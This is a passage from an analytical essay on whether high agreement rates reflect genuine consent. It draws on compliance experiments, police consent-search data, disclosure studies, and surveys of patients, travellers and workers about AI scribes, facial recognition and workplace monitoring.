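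Neither argument is conclusive. Someone who locks their phone to keep out thieves and nosy friends might still trust a university researcher with it for a minute. The 17 students were also a minority of the 91 who handed over unlocked phones in that experiment. The other 74 thought a reasonable person would have done the same, though some of them may have been justifying what they had just done. The researchers accept that their design can't settle whether the people who imagined the request or the people who got it showed their true preferences.

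The theories of voluntariness wouldn't settle the question in favour of the reluctant students either. Nobody threatened them, so Olsaretti's account would probably treat their choice as voluntary, like that of the patient in *Seeming Difficult*. Kiener's test is more demanding because it looks at how the researchers got the consent, and an experimenter could hardly justify a request "to check for some things" to a student who wanted to know why. The experiments do establish that mild social pressure, possibly helped by trust and inattention, is enough to get nearly everyone to say yes. A 95% consent rate for an AI system is therefore very little evidence that a deployer's patients or employees are willing.

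### Students, officers and doctors

Participants in the 2019 experiments were mostly women of about 20, and mostly white or Asian, whereas the people American police ask to submit to searches are disproportionately Black and Latino drivers. The stakes in the laboratory were also low. Students knew that a respected university was responsible for the study, and some may have feared losing their $5 if they refused. All of this could have made them more compliant than someone with more to lose would be.

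Other differences suggest that people would comply more often on the street than in the laboratory. A police officer has a badge and a gun, and refusing an officer can look like an admission of guilt. Students who knew the rules of university research would also have known that they could leave at any time, which most people stopped by the police don't believe. Sommers and Bohns list considerations on both sides and don't claim that the laboratory rate applies on the street. Records of real requests are better evidence of how often people comply there.

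The researchers didn't discuss doctors, but their experiments can be compared with a doctor asking to use an AI scribe. A patient depends on the doctor, which should make refusing harder than it is for a student who will probably never need anything from the experimenter again. But some patients may welcome the scribe, whereas nobody in the phone experiments stood to gain from having their phone searched. A clinic could see a very high rate of agreement because patients find it hard to refuse, because they want the scribe, or both. The rate wouldn't show how much each reason contributed.

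### Supplying the words

If people know they can refuse but can't find a polite way to do it, the person asking could provide one. In *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) tested this with the same phone request. Everyone heard that refusing wouldn't affect their payment or participation. The control group also heard that they could refuse if they liked, while the other group heard that if they wanted to refuse, they should say "I'd rather not". The experimenter then held out a small basket and waited.

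In the first study, of 174 people, those given the words to say no felt freer to refuse, averaging 4.7 on a 7-point scale against 4.3 for the control group. Fewer of them handed over their phones (70% against 80%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A second study, of 323 people, used a longer script that mentioned refusing more than once. Those who received it also felt slightly freer than the control group, at 4.8 against 4.5, and fewer complied (78% against 83%), though this difference wasn't statistically significant either.

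| Experiment | What people heard about refusing | Handed over an unlocked phone |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, first study | Nothing | 97% |
| 2019, second study | Nothing | 90% |
| 2019, second study | They had the right to refuse, without penalty | 83% |
| 2024, first study | They could refuse, without penalty | 80% |
| 2024, first study | They could say "I'd rather not", without penalty | 70% |
| 2024, second study | They could refuse, without penalty | 83% |
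| 2024, second study | They could say "I'd rather not" or "No, thank you", without penalty | 78% |

Pooling the two 2024 studies gives an effect on felt freedom of *d* = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores are spread). That is small by the conventions of psychology, but the researchers can be fairly confident that it isn't zero. The pooled effect on behaviour narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). If the drop in compliance is real, it is about seven percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal for every fifteen people asked.

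The effect was much larger in an earlier pilot study, where 58% of the people given the words complied, compared with 95% of the others. But each group had only 19 people, and the effect shrank when the researchers used the same script with more than 300. They therefore left the pilot out of their main pooled analysis. Including it makes the effect on behaviour statistically significant, so whether the words appear to change what people do depends partly on how much weight to give a study of 38 people.

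The table also suggests that a plain notice of the right to refuse may reduce compliance more than the 2019 experiment could detect. In the three studies where people heard such a notice, 80% to 83% complied, compared with 90% or more in the two where people heard nothing. Only one pair of those figures comes from a random comparison. The others come from different groups of students in different years, so the pattern is only a hint. It is consistent with the idea that a notice prompts some people to refuse and a ready-made phrase prompts a few more, while about seven in ten still comply.

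Schlund and colleagues think an intervention that makes people feel freer without reducing compliance will appeal to practitioners, such as charities that don't want to lose donations. The same combination is a reason for caution, because a hospital could adopt the phrase, get nearly as many patients to agree as before, and report that they felt free. Patients who were willing all along would benefit slightly, but the others would feel better about agreeing to something they still didn't want. The study also cites earlier research in which reminding people that they were free to say no tended to *increase* compliance, so someone could misuse such a reminder as a persuasion technique.

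These studies didn't vary how much power the person asking had. The researchers acknowledge that a polite script may not be enough when the person answering has less power, as a patient or an employee does. Saying "I'd rather not" makes a refusal polite, but it doesn't help an employee who worries that the manager will remember it at the next review.

### When the adviser admits an interest

Ethicists and regulators often want the person asking to disclose what they stand to gain. A doctor might have to explain that the clinic has a contract with the scribe's vendor, or that the software saves her an hour a day. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that this kind of disclosure can make people trust advice less but follow it more, even though it ought to make them more cautious.

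In the first experiment, members of the public in Pittsburgh worked in pairs, one as the adviser and the other as the chooser. The chooser picked one of two lotteries, each decided by rolling a die for small prizes. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it. Some advisers had a conflict of interest, because they would get a die roll of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B. Most of those advisers recommended B. The chooser could see all the prizes and chose while the adviser watched.

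When the adviser kept quiet about the conflict of interest, 42% of choosers picked the worse lottery, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it in writing. Choosers who received the disclosure and a recommendation of the worse lottery were less inclined to think the adviser had put their interests first. They also felt more pressure to help and more discomfort about turning the advice down. They were less pleased with their choice afterwards, which suggests they hadn't simply enjoyed being generous.

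The researchers repeated the experiment with more valuable prizes, up to a $50 voucher, mostly among students in North Carolina. This time, disclosure raised the share who picked the worse lottery from 30% to 75%. Higher stakes made choosers more careful when they did not know about the adviser's conflict of interest, but made almost no difference when the adviser disclosed it.

Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after people who beg in the street. A warning such as "I gain if you choose B" can sound like "please choose B". A third experiment supports this explanation. Some choosers learned of the conflict from the adviser, and others from a private note that the adviser didn't know they had seen. Both groups knew what the adviser stood to lose, and they trusted the advice about equally. Yet 75% of the first group picked the worse lottery, against 53% of the second. If choosers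 had only wanted to do the adviser a favour, the source of the information shouldn't have mattered. They seem to have cared whether the adviser would know that they had refused while understanding what the adviser stood to lose.

In medicine, patients may worry more about looking distrustful than about looking unhelpful. Schlund and colleagues note that refusing a request can insinuate something bad about the person who made it. A patient can have many reasons for declining a recording, and the doctor needn't take any of them personally. But once the doctor has mentioned a financial link with the vendor, the obvious reason is that the patient thinks the money has influenced the doctor. Declining then comes close to an accusation, and an anxious patient may agree to the recording to avoid making one.

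The lottery experiments involved strangers, small prizes and a choice with a plainly wrong answer. Agreeing to a recording in a consulting room is different, because for many patients it isn't the worse option. But XY's doctor made a similar disclosure when she said that she now relied on the scribe for her notes. Her statement was honest and relevant, but XY also learned from it that refusing would make the doctor's work harder. Sah and colleagues found that the pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. XY had the first two conditions at home with the clinic's forms, and lost them on arriving for the appointment.

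## How often people refuse when they are really asked

Between January and June 2006, police officers in Los Angeles asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. In Sommers and Bohns's research, online participants guessed on average that 65% of these drivers would agree, even though they could earn a dollar for an accurate answer.

The figures come from LAPD's *Arrest, Discipline, Use of Force, Field Data Capture and Audit Statistics* (2021), the online copy of a half-yearly report that the force had to publish under a court-supervised agreement. Officers also asked 36,612 pedestrians and 4,704 passengers. Of the 57,544 people asked in total, 34 refused, about one in 1,700.

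With a rate that low, officers may not have written down every refusal. In the LAPD report for the second half of 2003, 250 of 12,642 drivers refused, as did about one in 57 of all the people officers asked. A change in the paperwork seems a more plausible explanation for a thirtyfold drop in under three years than a real change in how often people refused.

Officers also had to note the legal ground for each search. In 2003 they listed consent for 9,302 drivers, 75% of those who had agreed. In 2006 they listed it for 97%. One possible explanation is that officers had started filling in the "asked" box only after a search based on consent, which would have left drivers who refused out of the count. Or they may have carried out consent searches on a larger share of the drivers who agreed, which wouldn't explain the drop in refusals. Either way, the 99.98% is weaker evidence about drivers than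 it looks.

Illinois has better records because its officers have reported both requests and refusals since 2007. Police agencies there get about ten days to check their results for errors, according to Alexander Weiss Consulting's *Illinois Traffic Stop Study, 2017*. Refusals are much more common in these records. Sommers and Bohns report that in 2011, 27% of white drivers refused when asked, as did 17% of Black drivers and 10% of Hispanic drivers. By 2017 the rate had fallen to 15% for white drivers and 13% for Black drivers, and was still 10% for Hispanic drivers.

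Race seems to matter more for who gets asked than for who refuses. In 2006, Los Angeles officers requested consent to search from about 9% of the Black drivers they stopped, 8% of the Hispanic drivers and 2% of the white drivers. When nearly everyone says yes, the officer's choice of whom to ask largely decides whose car the police search.

Some other counts are too small or too incomplete to give a refusal rate. Under a city ordinance, the St. Louis Metropolitan Police Department's *Consent Search Reporting* (2025) lists 21 consent searches and one refusal for the first three months of 2024. The department adjusted that total after training its officers in how to report. The NYPD's *Officer Request Consent to Search and Consent Given (Local law 20)* (2025) lists 5,192 requests that ended in consent in New York between April and June 2025, but it leaves out requests that were refused.

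| People asked | Period | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles drivers | July–December 2003 | 250 of 12,642 (2.0%) |
| Los Angeles drivers | January–June 2006 | 3 of 16,228 (0.02%) |
| Los Angeles pedestrians | July–December 2003 | 380 of 22,381 (1.7%) |
| Los Angeles pedestrians | January–June 2006 | 29 of 36,612 (0.08%) |
| White drivers in Illinois | 2011 | 27% |
| White drivers in Illinois | 2017 | 15% |
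| Black drivers in Illinois | 2011 | 17% |
| Black drivers in Illinois | 2017 | 13% |

### What a low number can mean

Even if a police force records every refusal, it can't tell from a 98% agreement rate how much of that agreement comes from contentment, ignorance or pressure.

In a 1996 US Supreme Court case, a defence lawyer pointed out that the Ohio officer involved had carried out 786 consent searches in one year without a single refusal. Sommers and Bohns recount two justices' responses. Justice Stevens thought so many people would act against their own interest only if they believed the law required it. Justice Scalia replied that a method can be effective without being unlawful, and he was right that a high rate of consent proves nothing by itself. Stevens's explanation looks incomplete after the phone experiments, in which most of the students who knew they could refuse handed over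 their phones anyway.

The legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Barry Friedman put the usual rate of agreement to car searches at 85% to 90%, and argue that people consent so often that the consent loses its meaning. That conclusion also requires that many of these people would refuse if refusing were easy. This is plausible for a roadside search, which gains the driver nothing except perhaps the officer's goodwill, but less so for an AI scribe, which some patients welcome.

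A change in the refusal rate is better evidence than the rate alone. If an organisation starts telling people something it used to leave out and refusals rise, some of the earlier agreement came from ignorance. If it stops asking face to face and refusals rise, some of the earlier agreement came from pressure. An unchanged rate is harder to interpret, because people may have been content all along or the change may have been too weak to help them. American police forces have made several such changes, though very few were clean experiments.

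### Warnings and written forms

In the mid-1990s Ohio briefly required its police to tell drivers, before asking to search their cars, that they were free to leave. Illya Lichtenberg compared highway patrol data from 1987 to 1997, before and after the change, and found no fall in the share of drivers who agreed. The patrol didn't ask noticeably less often either. Sommers and Bohns note that other things may have changed in Ohio over those years. They add that the warning didn't mention the right to refuse a search, and a nervous driver might not have inferred it from being free to leave.

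Some of the drivers who didn't believe the warning were right, because they refused and the police searched anyway. Lichtenberg learned this from interviews, but he surveyed only 54 of 799 motorists, so his sample may be unrepresentative.

New Jersey went further than Ohio. After a 1975 state court ruling, the state police began telling drivers about their right to refuse and used written consent forms for every consent search. Nearly thirty years later, 95% of drivers still agreed. There is no comparable figure from before 1975, so the forms could have raised refusals from almost nothing to 5%, or had no effect.

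After Fayetteville, North Carolina, introduced a written consent form in March 2012, the monthly average of consent searches fell from 4.2 per 10,000 residents to 0.22 (Epp and Erhardt, 2020, *The use and effectiveness of investigative police stops*). In a city of about 210,000 people, that is a drop from almost ninety searches a month to fewer than five. Consent searches also fell from 52% of all searches of motorists to 4%.

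The state's records cover searches but not requests, so Epp and Erhardt can't say whether officers had stopped asking or drivers had started refusing. If officers had kept asking as often as before, about nineteen drivers in twenty would have had to refuse to produce the drop. In New Jersey, with a similar form, about one in twenty did. Most of the fall in Fayetteville must therefore have come from officers asking less. They may have disliked the extra paperwork or noticed that the city council was watching. The council and the local press had argued about the policy for months, so some officers may have changed their habits before the form arrived, and Epp and Erhardt don't claim that the form alone caused the drop.

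The searches that Fayetteville gave up seem to have been of little use. Officers found about as much contraband as before, and the share of searches that found any rose by about seven percentage points. The homicide rate did not detectably change.

Durham, in the same state, adopted a written consent form in October 2014. *Summary of Durham Stops and Searches Before and After Written Consent Policy* (Baumgartner, Epp and Shoub, 2015) compares the six months before the change with the six months after. Consent searches fell from 62 a month to 29. But probable-cause searches, which need no permission because the officer claims good reason to expect evidence of a crime, rose from 31 a month to 80. Total searches rose from 102 a month to 122. In Fayetteville, probable-cause searches had fallen along with consent searches.

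Some Durham officers seem to have found another ground for searching when consent became harder to get. City totals can't show whether they did this to the same drivers who had just declined to sign. If an officer can search either way, refusing gains the driver little beyond a clearer record. The comparison also covers only six months, which is a short time for judging whether a police force has changed its practices.

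*Consent searches* (Dias, Epp and colleagues, 2024) found that consent searches turn up contraband less often than searches on probable cause. Police agencies that rely heavily on consent search more people but find similar amounts of contraband and make a similar number of arrests. The best evidence comes from Texas, where a Highway Patrol policy suddenly raised the rate of consent searches in two southern counties. The share of searches that found contraband dropped at the same time, so the additional drivers who agreed were mostly carrying none.

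Drivers may refuse so rarely partly because they are content to be searched, since a driver with an empty boot risks little by saying yes. But probable cause requires an officer to have some reason to search a particular car. An officer who gets consent needs no such reason, and drivers refuse too rarely to limit searches in the way that requirement does.

### Patients who never hear the question

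Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, has used AI scribes far more often than the police in these figures. According to its *AI assists in medical visit note taking*, 7,260 doctors used one in about 2.5 million patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. The Permanente Federation's *Lessons learned from the Kaiser Permanente rollout of ambient AI scribes* describes the software as working "with patient consent". If so, the 2.5 million counts only cases where people agreed, like the New York police's 5,192. To calculate a refusal rate, one would also need the number who declined, and to interpret it, the number of patients the doctors decided not to ask.

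Some patients are never asked. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used scribes, and watched five of them at work. Some doctors said they didn't introduce the scribe when they expected a patient to find it stressful. One said that in very sensitive appointments with a patient who is new to the scribe, "I usually just don't bring it up". The doctor apparently leaves the software off in these visits, so the patient loses no privacy, and the decision may well be kind.

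Not asking the patients who seem likely to refuse does distort the count, though. Suppose ten of a doctor's hundred patients would refuse. If she correctly guesses eight of those ten and never asks them, she'll get two refusals from 92 requests, and her clinic will report a refusal rate of about 2% instead of the true 10%. This habit isn't confined to Toronto. Clinicians at NYU Langone, an academic health centre in New York, said they used a "gut feeling" to spot the patients who wouldn't like the tool (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025, *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*). Both studies were small (the New York one had 18 clinicians), and neither counted how often this happens.

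In the Toronto study, the researchers left the room whenever a patient declined to be observed or the doctor decided not to use the scribe. They therefore saw only visits in which the patient had agreed to both observation and the scribe, and they learned about refusals only from the doctors' recollections.

Lack of time is another reason for doctors to say little. One of the Toronto doctors, who works at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a ten-to-fifteen-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. Kaiser Permanente's research division estimates that the software saved its doctors nearly 16,000 hours of documentation over those 2.5 million uses, or about 23 seconds a visit. A proper explanation takes several times longer than that. Doctors need to give it only once per patient, and many value the scribe more for letting them look up from the screen, but a short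 explanation still saves more time.

Patients probably agree more often when they are told less. When Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients, 82% accepted the AI scribe after a brief description, and 55% did after a fuller one that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved. Both rates would presumably be higher in a consulting room, with a doctor waiting for a reply. A single refusal rate would hide the gap between them, which suggests that some patients agree because they don't know these details.

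Some patients change their minds after the recording has started. A Toronto doctor described a patient who agreed to the scribe and later asked to have it turned off. In this doctor's experience, that request is usually a sign that someone is in a vulnerable and stressful situation. Another patient didn't want a sensitive problem recorded even after the doctor had promised to delete the recording. A third doctor recalled patients who nominally agreed and then kept asking questions about the scribe, which suggests that they agreed before they understood it. A clinic that notes consent only at the start of a visit will count most of these patients as willing. The St. Louis police form does have a separate line for people who revoke their consent, although nobody did in the first quarter of 2024.

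### Job applicants offered a human

In nearly all the requests so far, the person asking wanted a yes and the alternative was vague. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) describes a field experiment on hiring that gave some applicants two definite options. A recruitment firm randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions in all three groups. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

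Whether that choice was free depends on what the applicants believed about it. The firm had power over them because it could reject them without explanation. An applicant might have suspected that the firm preferred people comfortable with its new system, and that asking for a human would look awkward. The firm doesn't seem to have penalized either answer, but applicants couldn't check this, just as the patient in *Seeming Difficult* can't check how her doctor treats people who refuse. On Olsaretti's account, the choice still looks voluntary for most of them, because the alternative was the ordinary job interview they would have expected anyway.

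The 78% is also better evidence of willingness than a 98% yes rate from a police stop would be, because applicants could choose the human without rejecting anybody to their face and still receive the full service. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, which suggests that at least some were considering their own prospects. They may have expected a machine to be less judgmental, even though a person would assess the interview later. Others may just have wanted to get it over with.

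About 5% of the applicants whom the firm assigned to the AI without a choice ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. In the group with a choice, 22% picked the human. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so roughly three in four of the people who would have preferred a human probably went through with the AI interview when they had no choice. Many of them may have had only a slight preference. But an employer that counted only the applicants who walked out would have put the share who wanted a human at 5%. A hospital makes the same kind of measurement when it counts refusals but doesn't offer patients a comparable visit without AI.

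## What patients, travellers and workers say about refusing

A hospital can also survey patients about an AI scribe when no doctor is waiting for the answer. These surveys reveal reluctance that a count of refusals misses, but some patients who say they would refuse probably wouldn't. Most of the students who only imagined being asked for their phones expected to refuse, but nearly everyone who was actually asked said yes.

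### Two descriptions of the same scribe

The 103 patients in the New York study took an hour-long survey through Dscout, a commercial research app, and received $30. Lawrence and colleagues chose only NYU Langone patients who reported that a clinician had already used an AI scribe at one of their visits.

Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) agreed to the scribe after the brief description and 57 (55.3%) after the detailed one, so at least 27 accepted it on the brief description but not on the detailed one. The paper uses the word "consented", but its methods section describes answers to hypothetical scenarios, so the percentages are better read as predictions of what patients would do.

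NYU Langone's policy requires clinicians to get verbal consent at the start of each visit, so most of these patients had presumably agreed to a scribe in person. Nineteen of them still didn't agree to one when the survey briefly described it. Some may have disliked the experience, and others may have just gone along with it the first time.

Three-quarters of the patients said they were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 59% didn't want the vendor to have their data. So at least 42 patients agreed to the scribe as briefly described while objecting to the vendor having their data, which the tool normally depends on. They may have objected only to the vendor keeping or selling the data, but a patient who heard only the brief description couldn't have known whether it would.

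Many patients also expected to hold things back. For a routine physical examination, 63% said the scribe wouldn't change how they behaved. But 35% said they would likely censor themselves about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity, which includes XY's question about psychedelic mushrooms. Doctors especially need honest answers on these subjects.

The sample was unusual. More than four in five patients had a college degree, nearly half had household incomes of at least $100,000, and the study included only English speakers. These patients are probably better than most at questioning a doctor, so others might find refusing harder. Volunteers for a research app may also be more relaxed about technology than most patients, or better informed about its risks, so it's hard to say which way the sample skews the agreement figures.

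The 18 clinicians in the study, all early users of the tool, had noticed the pressure themselves. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one asked, adding that people sometimes agree to consent forms without reading them. Another thought power dynamics made good consent difficult without a long conversation, which there was no time for. A third said patients told him, "Anything to help you, Doc," and took this as a sign of good rapport. He may well be right, but people also say this when they are doing someone a favour, and the lottery players who learned of their adviser's interest did such a favour at their own expense.

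Many of the clinicians were unsure how the vendor stored the data. A family doctor in the Toronto study by Huang and colleagues also couldn't confidently answer patients with mental or sexual health concerns who asked about storage and access. Doctors may therefore be unable to give the longer description to patients who want it.

### A waiting room in England

For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed 55 people waiting for appointments at a hospital fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered the questions about AI, 26 said they would be likely to opt in to an AI scribe, 13 said they would be unlikely to, and 15 were neutral. The neutral patients would presumably be recorded under an opt-out system, and also under an opt-in system if a doctor asked them politely.

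Twelve people didn't want the clinic to use AI at all. Twenty-four wanted staff to ask for consent every time, and only six were happy to consent once for all future visits. But 13 said they would rather not be told about the scribe, a preference that consent procedures seldom allow for.

Nineteen patients also thought a doctor's recommendation would make them more likely to agree, while six thought it would make them less likely and 29 thought it would make no difference. Kathiramalai and colleagues infer that patients want to make their own decisions about their data. That may be true, but people are poor at predicting their own compliance, and these patients were guessing how they would respond to a doctor they hadn't yet seen that day.

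Only 54 people answered, so although 24% of them were unlikely to opt in, the share among all the clinic's patients could easily be 15% or 37%. The age pattern also looks unreliable. Eight of the 21 respondents aged 60 or over wanted no AI, compared with none of the 15 aged 45 to 59. A much larger Californian survey, however, found the most scepticism among the youngest patients.

### Fear of being the difficult patient

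Patients were reluctant to contradict doctors long before AI scribes. For *Authoritarian physicians and patients' fear of being labeled 'difficult' among key obstacles* (2012), Frosch, May and colleagues held six focus groups with 48 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The participants wanted to share decisions with their doctors, but even relatively affluent and well-educated people felt obliged to defer and feared that doctors would classify them as "difficult". One man of 64 wondered whether a doctor whose advice he had turned down would do what he asked but resent it, and so treat him slightly less well. According to a passage from the study quoted on the blog Health Populi, patients felt dependent on their doctors' good will because they knew they might have to come back.

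Adams, Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012) then surveyed a larger group for *Communicating With Physicians About Medical Decisions*, asking 1,340 people over 40 to imagine discussing treatment for heart disease. Some 93% said they would ask questions and 94% would discuss their preferences, but only 14% would voice disagreement if the doctor's recommendation conflicted with what they wanted. Although 79% felt able to disagree, only 14% thought it was socially acceptable.

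Among the people who wouldn't disagree, 47% feared being seen as a difficult patient, 40% thought disagreeing would damage the relationship, and 52% worried that it might interfere with getting the care they wanted. Reluctance did not detectably differ by age, race, education or income.

The 14% figure depends partly on the scoring. People answered on a 7-point scale, and the researchers counted them as willing only if their average was 5 or more, so anyone in the middle counted as unwilling. But the researchers scored willingness to ask questions the same way, so the scoring can't easily explain the contrast with 93%.

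These answers suggest that the patient in *Seeming Difficult* isn't unusually timid, and that she may fear more than awkwardness, since about half of the reluctant patients worried about their care. If her illness is serious, that fear could make her agreement non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account. Refusing a recording could be easier than refusing a treatment because it doesn't question the doctor's medical judgement. But the doctor benefits personally from the recording, so refusing it might feel more personal.

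### The camera at airport security

At many US airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs travellers at the checkpoint, and software compares the picture with the one on their ID. Travellers can decline, in which case an officer checks the ID by eye. The agency promises that declining takes no longer and that travellers who do so keep their place in the queue.

Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) collected travellers' accounts of this in *Comply to Fly?*, a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms from AI. They analysed 420 responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. More than half of respondents (55.5%) hadn't seen a sign about opting out, and 74% said they hadn't received clear information about the programme. Only four said an officer had asked aloud for their consent.

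Of the 174 people who didn't ask to opt out, 83 didn't know they could. The camera scanned another 48 before they could ask. Another 35 (20%) said they weren't comfortable asking or feared the consequences. Only eight gave none of these explanations. The checkpoint's records would presumably show 174 travellers who raised no objection.

Another 237 people asked to opt out. Of these, 195 succeeded, 29 failed, and 13 couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. Some respondents said officers had told them that the scan was mandatory, that the TSA would put them on a list, or that officers would call the police.

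Two respondents flew from Las Vegas in March 2025. When one asked to opt out, the officer said, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." The other respondent's officer closed the lane, left the traveller waiting for five minutes, spent five more checking the documents, and suggested "just allowing the photo next time". A traveller who has read the TSA's policy still doesn't know which response to expect.

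The League wants the TSA to stop using the technology, and it publicised the survey through its own website, social media and newsletters as part of a campaign that told people they could opt out. The respondents chose to take part, and 58% of those who answered the question had asked to opt out, which must be far above the rate among ordinary travellers. The percentages therefore can't show how common any of these experiences are. People who had a bad experience are more likely to respond, so rude officers are probably over-represented. But people who follow the League are more likely than others to know their rights, so ignorance of the right to refuse may be more common among travellers in general than among the respondents.

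Official figures, by contrast, undercount complaints. The TSA identified only 97 complaints about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, and its complaint system had no category for the subject. The League received 310 usable responses about flights from 2023 through February 2024, although it had a far smaller audience.

### Workers who know but have no say

Employers often introduce monitoring without asking anyone, so there are few refusals at work to count. Surveys give some idea of how much say employees think they have. For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 US union members in early 2025 and asked whether they had meaningful input into how technology is used at their job. Thirty-eight percent agreed and 34% disagreed,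 though the most common single answer was "strongly disagree".

About a quarter of the members said they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs but had no influence over technology at work. They are in much the same position as XY, who already understood the scribe, so a clearer privacy notice would do little for them.

Hertel-Fernandez also asked members about six protections that their union contracts might contain, such as an explanation of how the employer uses the data or a right to dispute decisions based on it. The most common, reported by 23%, was a duty to notify workers before introducing new tools, and 42% didn't know whether their contract had any of the six. None of the six was a right to refuse. Union members are also better placed than most American workers, who have no union to bargain for them.

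*Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers* (Mac, Yelin and colleagues) reports that 38% of workers interviewed in 2022 and 2023 said their employer tracked how fast they worked, and 24% feared losing their job for working too slowly or taking a break. Among people who couldn't stay in their job as long as they wished, 42% feared this. The questions were about pace and breaks, not objections to monitoring, but someone who thinks they could lose their job for taking a break is unlikely to object to the software that times it.

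The company Software Finder found that three-quarters of workers whose location isn't tracked say they would be unwilling to share it with their boss, according to ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control*. They are predicting their own behaviour, much as the students were when they felt confident about their phones, and some workers who are now tracked may have felt the same way beforehand.

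Employees can often avoid an AI tool without telling anyone, which they can't do with a keylogger. About a quarter of the workers surveyed by Omni Calculator, a commercial website, had avoided AI this way for at least one task. The survey didn't tie these refusals to particular reasons, but when it asked more generally why people skip AI, workers gave ordinary answers, such as that a task was too simple or that they didn't trust the tool's accuracy. We can learn little about pressure from this, but it does suggest that refusing can be easy when the boss never finds out.

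The clinicians who ask patients for consent are employees too. In The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), therapists at Kaiser Permanente said that the request they must make to patients doesn't cover how long the company keeps recordings, where it keeps them or who has access, partly because Kaiser hasn't told the therapists. Patients in the New York study wanted this information, among other details, before deciding. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser social worker and union steward, said that managers often recommend the AI scribe to staff who face discipline over late notes, which she called coercive.

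Marcucci-Morris negotiates with Kaiser for the union, and Kaiser says that doctors and patients have received the tool well. Whether she is right about coercion again depends on the baseline. If caseloads are reasonable, managers are offering struggling staff some help, but if therapists barely have time to go to the bathroom, as she says, they have to accept the scribe to avoid a penalty they shouldn't be facing. Either way, a therapist who fears for her job has a strong reason to hope that the patient says yes, and the patient may notice.

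### Five refusals in a thousand

Patients seem to refuse AI scribes very rarely in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation in which fewer than 0.5% of Kaiser's patients refused. In their own survey, 18.4% of respondents didn't agree to a scribe after a brief description, and 44.7% didn't agree after a detailed one.

Two larger surveys, both from northern California, help show whether the New York figures are unusual. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,893 patients at UC Davis Health before it introduced a scribe, and 19% expected the tool to have a negative effect on visits. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits in which the doctor had used one, and 18.9% would not like the doctor to use it again.

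| Who answered | What the number counts | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente patients at real visits | Refused the scribe | Fewer than 5 |
| Patients surveyed by Lawrence and colleagues | Didn't agree after a brief description | 184 |
| The same patients | Didn't agree after a detailed description | 447 |
| Patients surveyed by Shah and colleagues | Had a recorded visit and wouldn't like another | 189 |
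| Patients surveyed by Leiserowitz and colleagues | Expected the scribe to make visits worse | 190 |
| Patients surveyed by Kathiramalai and colleagues | Were unlikely to opt in | 241 |

The figure of 5 per thousand comes from a large Californian membership, and the 184 from a small group of New Yorkers on a research app, so the difference doesn't show that 179 patients in every thousand give in against their will. With only 103 respondents, chance could have put the 184 anywhere between about 120 and 270. Even 120 is far above 5, but the effects of the other differences between the groups are harder to measure.

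The most important difference is that the New York patients were only predicting whether they would refuse. Part of the gap is surely the forecasting error that Sommers and Bohns measured, although a predicted refusal may still be closer to what someone wants than a yes given in person. Kaiser's figure may also be misleadingly low. It comes from visits with standard notification, which could mean a spoken explanation or a sign on the wall, and patients who missed the sign wouldn't have known they could refuse. The count would be lower still if some of Kaiser's doctors avoid raising the scribe with patients who seem likely to object, as doctors in Toronto and New York do.

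The Stanford survey avoids one of these problems because it asked about something that had happened. Stanford required clinicians to tell patients about the recording beforehand, and patients could decline. All 2,202 respondents had gone through a recorded visit, and 416 of them would rather not have another. Some probably had no objection until they saw the scribe in use. Others may have had a mild preference against it that wasn't worth mentioning. The response rate is unknown, and 60% of the respondents were 70 or older. Stanford's refusal rate isn't reported either, so even here refusals and preferences can't be compared for the same patients.

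The surveys asked different questions in different places, but all found that roughly a fifth of respondents were reluctant. Though the agreement may be partly luck, it makes it unlikely that only one patient in two hundred would prefer a visit without the scribe.

### Perhaps people just don't mind

Very few patients refuse AI scribes, and most who agree are probably happy with them rather than secretly unwilling. In a Stanford survey, 70% of patients found the scribe helpful and 74% wanted it next time. In a UC Davis survey, 48% expected it to improve their visits and another 33% were neutral, and many were tired of watching the doctor type.

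A defender of the current practice could go further and say that the remaining fifth don't mind very much. People often give way on small things to be pleasant, and a patient who lets a tired doctor record the visit out of kindness has made her own choice, which Colburn would count as voluntary. Some of Stanford's 416 must be like this.

However, indifference doesn't easily explain why agreement in New York fell so much when patients learned more. More than 96% of them rated how the clinic would use the audio, where it would go and who could hear it as important to their decision. Many patients who seem not to mind may not have heard these details, so a hospital can't tell from their agreement how they feel about them.

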